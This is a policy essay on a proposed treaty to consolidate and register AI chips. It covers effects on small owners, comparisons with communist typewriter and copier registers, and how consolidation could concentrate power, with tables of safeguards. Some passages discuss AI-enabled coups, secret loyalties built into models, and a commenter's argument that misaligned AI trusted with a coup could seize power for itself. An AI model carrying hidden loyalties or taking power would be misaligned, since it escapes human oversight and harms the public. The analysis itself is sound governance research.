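These findings carry over only partly to AI chips. The CMA found that AI had not yet changed competition in cloud services much, and that few customers rented AI computing, most of them AI developers. It expected AI to matter more later. The market has grown quickly since then, and world spending on cloud infrastructure was 55 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Haranas. The CMA also acknowledged that customers value the quality and innovation they get from cloud providers. Some small owners might be glad to stop running their own machines.

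The MIRI draft allows a limit on chip production, which could do more to protect the largest firms. Newcomers can still grow. Amazon's share of cloud sales fell from 29 to 26 percent in a year, while SpaceX and Anthropic entered the top ten for the first time. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, customers outside Nvidia's five largest led the growth in its data-center sales, according to Epoch AI. If production were limited to replacements and modest growth, newcomers would have few chips to buy, and the companies that owned 71 percent at the end of 2025 might keep roughly that share while the agreement lasted.

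### What could protect small owners?

The most direct remedy is an independent host, which rents out space but sells no AI or cloud services. In the worked example, the index would stay at 2,250 even if all ten small operators moved there. An independent host would be cheaper to set up than a cloud company because tenants bring their own chips. A hall for 250 universities with 40 H100s each would hold 10,000 chips and need about 13 megawatts. Inspectors would have one additional site to cover instead of 250. But nobody could build many such halls in 120 days.

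A government could run the facilities itself, as public research centers already do with supercomputers. It would have no competing product to favor, but it could put its own agencies' computing jobs first, and a company might not want its models in a government building.

Where no independent or public host is available, the law could require a large operator to accept any chip owner that meets the treaty's rules, and to give it the same repairs, network speed and notice of price changes as its own AI division. Enforcing these equal-access duties would require a regulator that can act quickly, and recent experience with cloud companies is discouraging. An inquiry group at the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) recommended that the authority prioritize investigations that could lead to binding rules for Amazon and Microsoft. In March 2026 the CMA's board decided not to do so for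 the time being, according to Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*.

The board accepted voluntary steps instead. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), both companies would drop their data fees for at least 180 days for British customers who switch provider, and make it easier to connect their clouds to others. The board planned to review progress after six months. Tech Policy Press notes that the commitments are not binding and came three years after the investigation began. A start-up with a hostile host could not wait three years, because its chips would be well out of date by then.

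The European Union has moved toward imposing binding duties on Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. Its officials reached a preliminary view that the services should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, according to Telecompaper's *Microsoft, AWS named gatekeepers under EU competition law*. Gatekeepers can be required to work with competitors' products and to sell services separately. In October the decision was still a draft, which the EU planned to adopt in November, according to *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026). A consolidation treaty could include similar duties in its conditions for declared facilities, so that they applied from the first day.

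Price rules would stop a host from overcharging tenants who must keep their chips in a declared facility. A regulator could cap the fee at the host's costs plus a fixed margin. The host might respond by inflating its reported costs or letting service decline, so a cap works best alongside a duty to give tenants equal access. If space were short, a cap would also leave more applicants than places, and someone would have to choose among them.

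Compensation helps owners but doesn't affect concentration in hosting. Paying for the university's chips would cost about $1.25 million at the 2025 price, but five years of hosting at the hypothetical rate would cost another $780,000, so a fair scheme for owners who keep their chips would cover the move and the extra running costs. Buying owners out could make concentration worse, because if a government resold the chips to a large operator, ownership would become more concentrated as well as hosting.

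Raising the threshold would spare the smallest owners. A limit of 64 H100s would exempt the university, and a limit of 1,000 would also exempt the start-up. Koopmanschap and Barten note that enforcement costs rise as a threshold falls, because more people can then break the agreement. A higher limit would therefore save inspectors money too, but it would weaken the ban, since an exempt owner with 1,000 H100s could break it in 12 days.

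Charging for inspections by the chip could remove much of the burden shown in the table of four owners without changing the threshold. Spread across all four owners' chips, the same $2 million a year would come to about $19 per chip. The university would pay about $760 a year instead of $500,000, and the very large operator would pay about $1.9 million. Small owners could then afford to keep their chips on site if inspectors were willing to visit. The Executive Council could similarly help newcomers under a production limit by reserving part of each year's new chips for buyers outside the largest firms.

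## Is registering chips like registering typewriters and copiers?

With a chip register, a government would know who owns powerful general-purpose machines and where they are. Communist governments in Eastern Europe kept similar records of typewriters and copiers, largely because they feared what people might print. Opponents of consolidation can reasonably ask whether a list of AI chips would end up serving the same purpose.

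### Romania's typewriter rules

Romania first tried registration in 1950, when a decree required owners of typewriters and duplicating machines to register them with the militia, the ordinary police. According to an unevaluated intelligence report, CIA's *Purpose of Decree of 9 July 1950* (1950), the authorities hoped to stop clandestine leaflets and insulting letters to officials by registering the machines and then confiscating them from people the regime did not trust.

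Nicolae Ceaușescu's government returned to the idea with Decree 98, which took effect on April 28, 1983. The stated purpose was again to stop anti-communist leaflets, according to Time's *The Last Page in the Typewriter*. In May the interior ministry issued detailed rules, held in English translation by the US military document archive DTIC. The rules mainly cover state enterprises and other organizations, which had 90 days from the decree's publication to register every typewriter, including broken ones and those kept for historical purposes.

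Each year, an organization had to type a sample of every letter, number and symbol on each of its typewriters. Typewriters develop small defects in their letters, so the police could compare the samples with an anonymous leaflet to identify the machine. The organization's secret documents office kept the samples for five years, and if a typewriter moved, its samples went with it. Repair shops could accept only registered machines and had to record which letters they had repaired. When a typewriter was beyond repair, the militia took the metal arms that carried the letters. If a typewriter disappeared, the organization had to report it within 24 hours.

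A private buyer needed written clearance from the militia. The May rules give no grounds for refusing clearance and set no penalties. The Eighth Hungarian Tribe (1983), an émigré magazine bitterly hostile to Ceaușescu, reported that private owners had to take their machines to the police, who "fingerprinted" them, and that "loyal citizens" got permits. An account from the mid-1980s, republished by the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, describes yearly inspections at police stations to check that nobody had tampered with the keys.

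### Soviet copiers

Most Soviet samizdat (underground writing that people copied and passed on themselves) was typed, according to University of Toronto Libraries' *About Samizdat*. But photocopiers worried the authorities because they were much faster. The CIA's *Eroding the Soviet Culture* describes their arrival in the early 1960s as a nightmare for the KGB, the Soviet security service.

People sometimes got around Soviet controls on copiers. A contributor to The Christian Science Monitor's *Xerox, KGB, and other tidbits* found six Xerox machines in the back office of a Soviet newspaper. Anyone who wanted a copy needed signed permission from an official who reviewed the material first. The contributor talked their way past this rule several times, and staff got into the locked office after hours to make their own copies. A reader quoted in openDemocracy's *Samizdat in Samara* remembers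 photocopied books of 500 to 600 pages, which people borrowed for a day or two, and a friend who waited a month for a crime novel.

The Soviet government relaxed its controls in the late 1980s. In September 1989, legislative committees approved a law that let citizens publish without prior permission, according to *This Day In History*. Publishers still had to register, and the state could suspend publications for reasons such as calling for the violent overthrow of the existing order. Controls on copiers loosened at about the same time.

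Some popular stories about these controls are unreliable. The blog post *Disadvantages of Typewriters* says the East German secret police used a library of type samples to trace the reports of Lutz Eigendorf, a physicist who defected in 1984, to the woman who typed them. The best-known Lutz Eigendorf was a footballer who defected in 1979 and died in 1983. The office-equipment dealer Cobb Technologies writes that businesses selling typewriters in the early Soviet Union had to send type samples to the KGB, which did not exist until 1954. Associated Press' *From typewriters registered with police to smart phones* (2014) reports that Romanian shops did not sell typewriters. Typewriters may well have been scarce, but the 1983 rules set out how shops could sell them to individuals.

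### Did the registers suppress underground publishing?

Romania had less samizdat (underground publishing) than Poland, Hungary or the Soviet Union. Radio Romania International's *The Underground Press in Communist Romania* (2016) attributes this to Ceaușescu's political police, the most repressive in the region, and describes typewriter registration as one of their methods. But Poland registered equipment too. A regulation in Dziennik Ustaw, its official gazette, required owners of certain printing equipment to register it again by the end of 1984. Registration alone therefore can't explain why Romania had less samizdat.

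Romanian dissidents' experiences also suggest that other methods mattered more than typewriter registration. Ernő Borbély, a philosophy teacher who organized a small Hungarian opposition group, recalled wiretaps and informers everywhere. He kept the core of his group to three people and got many of his texts from abroad. Valentin Hurduc, who worked in the Communist Party newspaper's print shop, smuggled out parts and built a press at home. According to RCI USA's *The History of Romania in One Object* (2020), he scattered 20,000 leaflets in Bucharest in 1988 and 1989, and the police never caught him. They quickly caught most of the others who threw leaflets or wrote slogans on walls, and a typewriter register would not have helped them find the people who wrote on walls.

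Czechoslovakia's secret police tried to identify samizdat typists by matching defects in the typed characters to particular machines, according to the Museum of Literature's *Věra Jirousová’s Remington typewriter*. But a match helped the police mainly because the text was already illegal. Soviet courts convicted more than 8,000 people between 1956 and 1987 under two laws against anti-Soviet speech, according to Gateway to Russia's *Samizdat*. The registers seem to have helped police forces that already had informers and laws against criticism, though nobody has shown by how much.

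### What the two kinds of register have in common

AI chips, like typewriters, have many harmless uses, and a government would register them because of what someone might make with them. A later government can use the register for something else. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse parts of their agreement for authoritarian ends, including the centralization of chips, the monitoring of training and the tracking of researchers.

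The paperwork is strikingly similar:

| Duty | Typewriters in Romanian workplaces, 1983 | AI chips under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| First registration | Within 90 days | Within 120 days |
| Moving a machine | Report within five days afterward | 14 days' notice and approval beforehand |
| Scrapping a machine | In front of a commission that includes a militia delegate | Under inspectors' supervision |
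| Checking its use | Yearly type samples, kept for five years | Continuous monitoring |

The chip rules are stricter in some ways. A chip owner would need permission before moving a chip, while a Romanian office could move a typewriter across town and report it afterward. Many small chip owners would also have to send their machines to someone else's building, while the office could keep its typewriters on site.

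Democracies also keep track of some general-purpose equipment. In the United States, people who sell or import pill presses must report the transactions to the Drug Enforcement Administration and identify the buyer. Vitamin companies and counterfeiters can use the same machine, so the reports help investigators notice an unlikely customer. Few people would call this a threat to free speech, because pill presses aren't used to produce speech. AI chips are harder to classify because they can be used to produce political writing as well as dangerous models.

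### Where the comparison breaks down

Romania's register was meant to stop criticism of the government, while the one in the MIRI draft is meant to stop the development of superintelligence. But a stated purpose gives little protection, because a new government can change it and keep the same list. It is safer to judge a register by what it would let a hostile government do.

One typewriter is enough to write a leaflet, so if Romania had exempted anyone with fewer than 16, it would have exempted nearly everyone it was worried about. A chip register can exempt small holdings because the training it is meant to prevent takes so much computing. Few individuals own more than 16 H100s, so the register would mostly list companies, universities and government agencies. A dissident could still run a downloaded AI model on a smaller machine at home without registering it.

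Police also could not trace an AI-written leaflet to a chip the way they could use type samples to trace a typed one to a typewriter, because copies of the same model can produce the same sentence on different chips. They would need records of who had used the chips and what they had asked the model. Those records would come from monitoring customers, so such monitoring is a much greater danger to dissidents than a list of serial numbers.

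Police in democracies have matched typed pages to machines too. Attenberger and Kanaskie (1981) gave FBI investigators guidance on this in *Examination of a Typewritten Document*. But the United States had no general register of typewriters, so agents needed other evidence to find a machine. Defendants could also challenge the match in court. A chip register would be less dangerous with similar limits, such as requiring police to get a court order before searching it and banning its use for anything except the treaty.

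International oversight would be a limited safeguard, because foreign inspectors would be looking for chips that a government had hidden and would have no duty to protect citizens from that government. The treaty would also require members without independent courts to create a register, and would give them a respectable reason for having one.

### How a limit of 16 chips could become a limit of one

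The exemption for small owners is the most important difference from the Romanian rules, and it may not last. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold each year, the limit has to fall with it to keep unmonitored owners from training more capable models:

limit after *t* years = 16 ÷ 3ᵗ H100s

The limit would reach a single H100 in about two and a half years (3ᵗ = 16, with t in years). At 2025 prices, the largest holding exempt from declaration would then be worth about $30,000.

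One year later the limit would be a third of an H100, roughly the peak 8-bit speed of Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card released in 2022 for about $1,600. After three and a half years, then, a student could cross the limit with a single gaming computer, although the notes on If Anyone Builds It say nobody would cross the original 16-chip limit by accident with a few old gaming consoles.

The comparison with typewriters would then be much closer, because the register would cover huge numbers of ordinary people and the machines they bought for games, work or study. Monitoring could also be more intrusive than it was in Romania. A type sample showed only what a machine's letters looked like, but checking for forbidden training could require software that monitors what a home computer does.

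Scher and colleagues object to such monitoring on moral grounds, whether or not it would work. If governments instead left the limit at 16 H100s, two and a half years later an unmonitored owner could train a model that would have needed 256 H100s at the start.

The threefold figure is a historical average, and progress can be much more sudden. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. Another advance of that size would mean cutting the limit from 16 H100s to about two at once. Slower progress would give governments more time:

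| Yearly fall in computing needed | Time until the limit is one H100 | Time until it is a third of an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 2-fold | 4 years | 5.6 years |
| 1.5-fold | 6.8 years | 9.5 years |
| 1.1-fold | 29 years | 41 years |

Starting with a higher limit would not help for long. At the threefold rate, a limit of 1,000 H100s would have to fall to a single H100 in a little over six years. Scher and colleagues want an agreement that could last for decades, so they would have to nearly halt progress in training methods to keep household computers out of the register for that long.

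A country could at least keep the register from expanding without public debate by insisting that its own legislature, not the treaty's bodies, approve any limit below 16 H100s. Other members might then doubt that the country would keep up with changes to the agreement.

### Restricting research instead

Scher and colleagues would slow this progress by banning research that leads toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea" but consider them necessary. Work on specific applications, such as self-driving cars, could continue. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research. Governments would check on these people through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.

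A research ban would spare millions of computer owners from registration, but critics may see it as a further restriction on liberty. An owner can count chips to tell whether they exceed a limit, but a research ban applies to ideas, so a mathematician with a faster way to fit a statistical model might not know whether publishing it was legal. An official would have to read the work to decide. The ban might also grow, because Scher and colleagues would extend it to any other approach to AI that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

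In this respect the research ban resembles the Soviet speech laws more than the typewriter register. The resemblance is limited because the ban would cover a narrow technical field and leave people free to criticize the government, or the ban itself. Still, the communist registers were dangerous mainly when combined with laws about what people could write, and the MIRI draft would also combine a chip register with a law about what people may study.

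Scher and colleagues reply that the United States already restricts the publication of nuclear research and extensively surveils people, including Americans. They suggest safeguards such as narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries. They also argue that the present course is more dangerous to liberty, because a private company could build superintelligence controlled by perhaps one to ten people.

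The nuclear precedent is weaker than it looks. In 1979 a US court temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. AI methods would probably be even harder to contain, since many more people work on them and can test an idea on an ordinary computer. American courts might also object. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, but left room for the government to regulate it for national security reasons.

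The argument about superintelligence is stronger, but it depends on how likely and how close that danger is. Someone who expects a few people to gain control of a superintelligence within several years could accept a research ban as the smaller loss of freedom. But if they think this is unlikely, the ban would take away some freedom of inquiry, possibly for decades, to prevent something that might never have happened.

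## Would consolidation concentrate power over computing?

Many critics of consolidation worry that a small group could end up controlling most of the computing that AI depends on, which is a larger fear than misuse of a chip register. "Control" can mean at least five powers over chips: to house them, own them, use them, see what they do, and stop them.

### Five powers over one chip

Each power over the same chip can belong to someone different. Oracle might own a chip, a property company might house it and OpenAI might rent it. Oracle's billing system would record how long it was busy, and the local electricity company could stop it by cutting the supply. Each of the main arrangements would divide the powers differently:

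| Power | Today | National consolidation | Remote control | Shared custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | Data-center companies, plus many small owners | Operators of declared facilities | As today | Several host countries |
| Own | Mostly five American companies | As today | As today | The partner governments or their joint company |
| Use | Owners and their customers | The same people, within the treaty's limits | The same people, while their licenses last | Partners, in agreed shares |
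| See | Operators, to a limited extent | Operators, governments and foreign inspectors | Whoever receives the chips' reports | Staff from all the partners |
| Stop | Operators, power suppliers and the host government | The same, plus the inspection body by order | Whoever issues the licenses | An agreed number of partners, or a host that cuts the power |

National consolidation here means the MIRI draft's version, in which most chips stay in their owners' countries. It changes who houses the small clusters and lets many more people see what chips are doing, but ownership stays mostly the same.

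The power to choose which chips to switch off can be worth as much as owning them. Suppose a government owns 10,000 of a country's 100,000 H100-equivalents. By switching off the other 90,000, it would control all of the country's working capacity without seizing any chips. Nvidia chips provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). An off-switch in Nvidia's chips alone could therefore eventually reach most of the world's capacity.

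### How concentrated is computing already?

The available figures for the United States and China measure different things:

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of known AI clusters, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |
| Where AI computing capacity has ended up since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Capacity that companies owned at the end of 2025 | 71%, counting only the five largest owners | Just over 5%, without smuggled chips |

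The cluster figures come from Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country*. The estimates of where capacity ended up, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, use customs records and include the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's ownership figure for China excludes smuggled chips. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total.

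Most other governments have little computing at home to seize. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than one Indiana site that Amazon built for Anthropic, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). For these countries, the more likely danger is that a foreign host or supplier cuts them off.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that companies' share of total AI supercomputer performance rose rapidly between 2019 and 2025, while the shares of governments and universities shrank. OpenAI used roughly 8 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If both rates continued, OpenAI's share would rise by a third each year, to about 20 percent by the end of 2028.

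Consolidation would therefore add to existing concentration. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widely spread access to AI is automatically safe, and that concentration alone is not enough to conclude that a catastrophe would follow. Anyone who predicts one has to explain how concentrated influence becomes harmful and why nobody manages to correct it. This might happen in at least three ways.

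### A government uses domestic facilities to stay in power

A ruler who wants to hold on to power illegally needs soldiers who obey and officials who keep the state running, and any of them can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could do much of this work, so a small group would need far fewer people to cooperate. They identify three main risk factors: AI systems loyal to a single leader, secret loyalties built into a model, and a small group's exclusive access to the most capable AI.

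Consolidation matters mainly for exclusive access. To read intercepted messages or write propaganda on a large scale, a government needs a finished model and many chips to run it. The MIRI draft treaty limits training but allows inference on existing models, so a government could use every data hall in the country for political surveillance and still comply. Foreign inspectors might see that the chips were running inference and have no violation to report.

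Suppose a country has 90,000 H100-equivalents in three large halls and another 10,000 in 200 small clusters. Its government can already take the 90,000 quickly. If the small clusters moved into the large halls, the government could take all 100,000, a gain of 11 percent. The universities, newspapers and small companies that had the other 10,000 in their own buildings would lose a much larger share of their chips, because they could keep only what fell below the 16-chip limit.

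That exemption would probably let an opposition party run one of the top open models in its own office, though the government would have thousands of times as much computing power. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) puts the weights of these models at about one terabyte, which would fit in the memory of 16 H100s.

However, the exemption would last only while the available models stayed fairly safe. Barnett, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, writes that if anyone created a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would also have to consolidate and monitor the small clusters that could run it. Independent groups would then lose their last private computing when AI had become most powerful.

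The rule adds little to a ruler's power in countries where the government already directs the companies that own the chips. It adds more where universities and companies can refuse an official's request, because it would put their machines in buildings where refusing would do less to stop the official.

### An operator and officials help each other

A government can gain power over computing without soldiers if a friendly company cooperates, and each favor they exchange would look like ordinary administration. Officials could approve the company's facilities quickly and keep finding faults in a competitor's. In return, the company could tell officials when an opposition group's chips were busy, or take months to repair them.

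Much of this danger exists without consolidation. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a 2026 forum post, discusses Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws, to selected users. The author considers the restriction sensible, but it let one company decide, by its own criteria, who could use a strategically important model and who could prepare defenses against it. The author thinks such control is a nearer danger than an AI system carrying out a coup by itself, and expects plotters to put pressure on whoever controls access.

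Consolidation would add a permit system that officials could abuse. Ansari warns that central control over access to computing would give established AI companies opportunities to capture their regulators, and could suppress academic and open-source research. Today, a university that criticizes a minister still has the chips on its own campus. Under the rule, it would need space in a certified facility, and both the host and the certifying agency could obstruct its access.

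The same companies might also oppose the treaty. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, possibly using their own AI systems to sway the public. If they failed to stop the treaty, they would presumably try to shape its rules.

Barnett recommends that governments start now by limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing through the cloud. He argues that these measures would impose little burden today and make a later halt much easier to enforce. But they would also give large operators more power over other people's computing before any treaty limited how they used that power. Governments should therefore require operators to treat customers equally, since a small buyer whom an operator turned away could no longer buy its own machines.

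### Someone captures the inspection body

The danger that an inspection body could be captured would be almost entirely new, because no international body oversees the use of AI chips today. The Coalition Technical Body's records and its power to grant exemptions would make it worth capturing. A government could place loyal people on the body's staff, and a company could offer the body's inspectors well-paid jobs. A thief who got into the records would learn where the world's large clusters are.

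The vetoes of the United States and China would make it hard for either country to use the body against the other, but would not protect anyone else if the two governments cooperated. For instance, they could exempt a joint project from the ban while inspectors enforced it in every other country. Only those two governments could then legally train more powerful models.

Ending the halt could create a similar problem. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, including years of success in alignment research, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored AI development project. They add that world leaders may want power concentration dealt with first. The Executive Council would probably judge whether the world had met these conditions, and its members would have a strong interest in who ran the project.

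A captured body could do less harm if it could monitor chips but not control them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement limited to verification would not significantly increase governments' ability to abuse their power, because owners would always know what they were verifying and could refuse an illegal demand. The MIRI draft protects owners less. It requires them to switch off any chips whose use the Technical Body cannot verify, so an owner who refused a demand might have to stop computing.

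### The case for leaving chips dispersed

Some advocates of decentralized AI reject central control altogether. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the machine-learning teaching organization fast.ai, argued in a 2023 essay against licensing AI development and monitoring it closely. He accepts that AI may become powerful enough to threaten society, and his best argument gets stronger the more dangerous one expects AI to be. If AI does become that powerful, reserving the strongest models for approved companies and governments would give them an advantage that everyone else may never be able to reverse. The people who most want power would also have a strong incentive to join the approved group.

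The objection that consolidation would concentrate power is strongest against a licensing system in which approved developers keep advancing while others may not. A halt that also binds governments and leading companies would prevent them from developing more powerful models. But the objection is nearly as strong against a halt if the treaty's leading members exempt themselves, or if a single project takes over when the halt ends.

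Dispersing AI chips has dangers too. If one misaligned system or one engineered virus could kill millions of people, every additional group able to make one would increase the risk. Wider access would also help defenders, but an attacker needs to succeed only once, and defenders might need years to prepare.

Rejecting consolidation would not by itself disperse computing, since five companies would still own most of it. To be consistent, people who want computing decentralized would have to support spreading chips much more widely. Barnett fears that outcome because governments might never be able to find the chips again. Both sides are trying to avoid an irreversible mistake, so they disagree largely about which mistake is more likely.

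### Would an unrestrained race concentrate power more?

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse their plan, but argue that a race to build superintelligence would concentrate power more. A superintelligence that did what its controllers wanted could give a handful of people unrivaled economic and military power, whereas a halt would leave time to create institutions to govern it.

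Their main reason for a halt, though, is that superintelligence might not be aligned at all, in which case no human group would rule. Their reply on authoritarianism therefore matters most to readers who are more hopeful about alignment than they are. It also assumes that the halt would hold and that, without it, very few people would control superintelligence.

A simple model shows how much depends on them. Let *r* be the chance that a race ends with a few people gaining lasting power, and *g* the chance that abuse of the treaty has the same result while the halt holds. If the halt fails, the race resumes with the chips already gathered in fewer places, which adds a further danger *d*. If *f* is the chance that the halt fails, then:

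risk under the treaty = (1 − *f*) × *g* + *f* × (*r* + *d*)

The treaty reduces the danger only if this is lower than *r*. Nobody knows the real values, but suppose *g* and *d* are both 5 percent:

| Chance that a race gives a few people lasting power | The treaty lowers that danger if the halt's chance of failing is |
|---|---|
| 20% | Below 75% |
| 10% | Below 50% |
| 6% | Below 17% |
| 5% or less | No chance of failure is low enough |

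People who think a race is quite likely to end in rule by a few should support the treaty on these grounds, even if it would probably fail. Those who expect several competing companies, open models and ordinary regulation to keep power divided should conclude that the treaty adds to the danger, though they might still support it to prevent extinction, which the calculation doesn't include.

A long halt gives more time for abuse, and Scher and colleagues think the halt might need to last for decades. If the chance of a lasting seizure of power through the treaty were 0.5 percent a year, the cumulative chance would be about 5 percent after ten years and 14 percent after 30. A 30-year halt would then be more likely to lead to such a seizure than a race with a 10 percent risk of one, even if the halt never failed.

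A halt might not hold. Scher and colleagues name countries outside the agreement and secret state projects within it as threats, and acknowledge that they can't easily predict how well their measures would work. Barnett cites estimates of progress in training methods as fast as sixtyfold a year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to a single H100 in about eight months instead of two and a half years. The treaty might then fail or expand to home computers, and that expansion would make abuse more likely.

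It is also uncertain whether a race would leave superintelligence in a few hands. OpenAI's growing share of computing is some evidence that it would. But the post on Claude Mythos points out that AI capabilities have tended to spread quickly to competitors, and eventually to open models. If AI can speed up its own development, however, a lead of a few months might be enough for one company or government to stay ahead permanently.

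The dangers of human and AI takeover may also be connected. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter argued that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with that task, making it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves. If that is right, a coup using the treaty's own facilities could cause the disaster the treaty is meant to prevent. Safeguards against abuse would then matter even to someone who cares only about misaligned AI.

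### Which safeguards would block which abuse?

| Safeguard | Government entrenches itself | Operator and officials cooperate | Inspection body is captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow legal powers | Weak once the ruler ignores the law | Useful, since officials have fewer favors to trade | Strong if members can refuse demands outside the mandate |
| Split authority | Weak if one person controls every agency | Strong | Useful |
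| Approval by several parties | Weak, unless foreign parties can withhold something the chips need | Useful | Strong unless the parties collude |
| Public reporting | An early warning at best | Strong | Useful |
| Expiry dates | Useful before a takeover, but not after it | Weak | Useful |
| Independent courts | Useful while the ruler obeys them | Strong | Weak unless the treaty gives a court jurisdiction |

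Inspectors with narrow powers might be allowed to establish whether chips are training a model but not to record who the customers are or what they write. Baker and colleagues leave small-scale computing out of their proposals, which they say limits the potential for government overreach. They suggest the threshold could be as high as hundreds of thousands of chips. The MIRI draft would need much broader powers, because much smaller clusters could break its stricter ban on training.

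Splitting authority makes private deals harder because more people have to take part. The Atomic Energy Commission once both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States. In 1974, Congress abolished it and gave regulation to a separate commission. A government could likewise keep the agency that certifies data centers separate from the agencies that approve training or buy computing.

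Engineers might also be able to let inspectors monitor a country's chips without being able to shut them down. In one design that Baker and colleagues describe, a few of the country's own chips would issue the licenses that keep its other chips running. Inspectors would monitor the requests but could not refuse them, so even a captured inspection body could not shut down the country's computing, though it could misuse what it learned.

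Requiring several parties to approve a shutdown prevents any one of them from ordering it alone, but it doesn't help if they all agree on the same target. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain and an advocate of decentralized technology, suggested a way around this in 2025. As a last resort, large AI chips would need weekly signatures from several international bodies, and each signature would cover every chip or none. Nobody could then use the system against a single newspaper or company. But stopping one dangerous project would also shut down the same kind of chips in every hospital that relied on them.

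Public reporting would be most useful for exposing deals between operators and officials, which are hard to notice from a single case. Each operator could publish how much of its capacity government agencies use, and how long it takes to repair tenants' machines compared with its own. The certifying agency could publish every refusal and exemption with its reasons. If the government's share of a data hall rose from 5 to 40 percent in three months, legislators could ask why. Military use would probably stay secret, so a government planning to abuse its power could hide the work by labeling it military.

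Expiry dates force a legislature to decide whether officials still need their powers. They should apply to those domestic powers but not to the training ban itself, because companies and governments would prepare to race as the end of the ban approached. But renewal can become routine. In 2012, 2018 and 2024, the US Congress renewed the program for surveilling foreigners abroad without individual warrants, each time after an argument about its effect on Americans.

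Courts have stopped a government from taking over industrial sites before. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of most American steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 55 days later that he had no authority to do so, and he returned the mills. In 55 days, 100,000 seized H100s could do about 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or run a surveillance system the whole time, so judges would need to be able to freeze a seizure of chips within hours.

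Truman obeyed the court, but a ruler who intended to stay in power illegally might not. The outcome would then depend on whether soldiers, police and the data center's engineers refused to help. If Davidson and colleagues are right, AI would make those refusals matter less.
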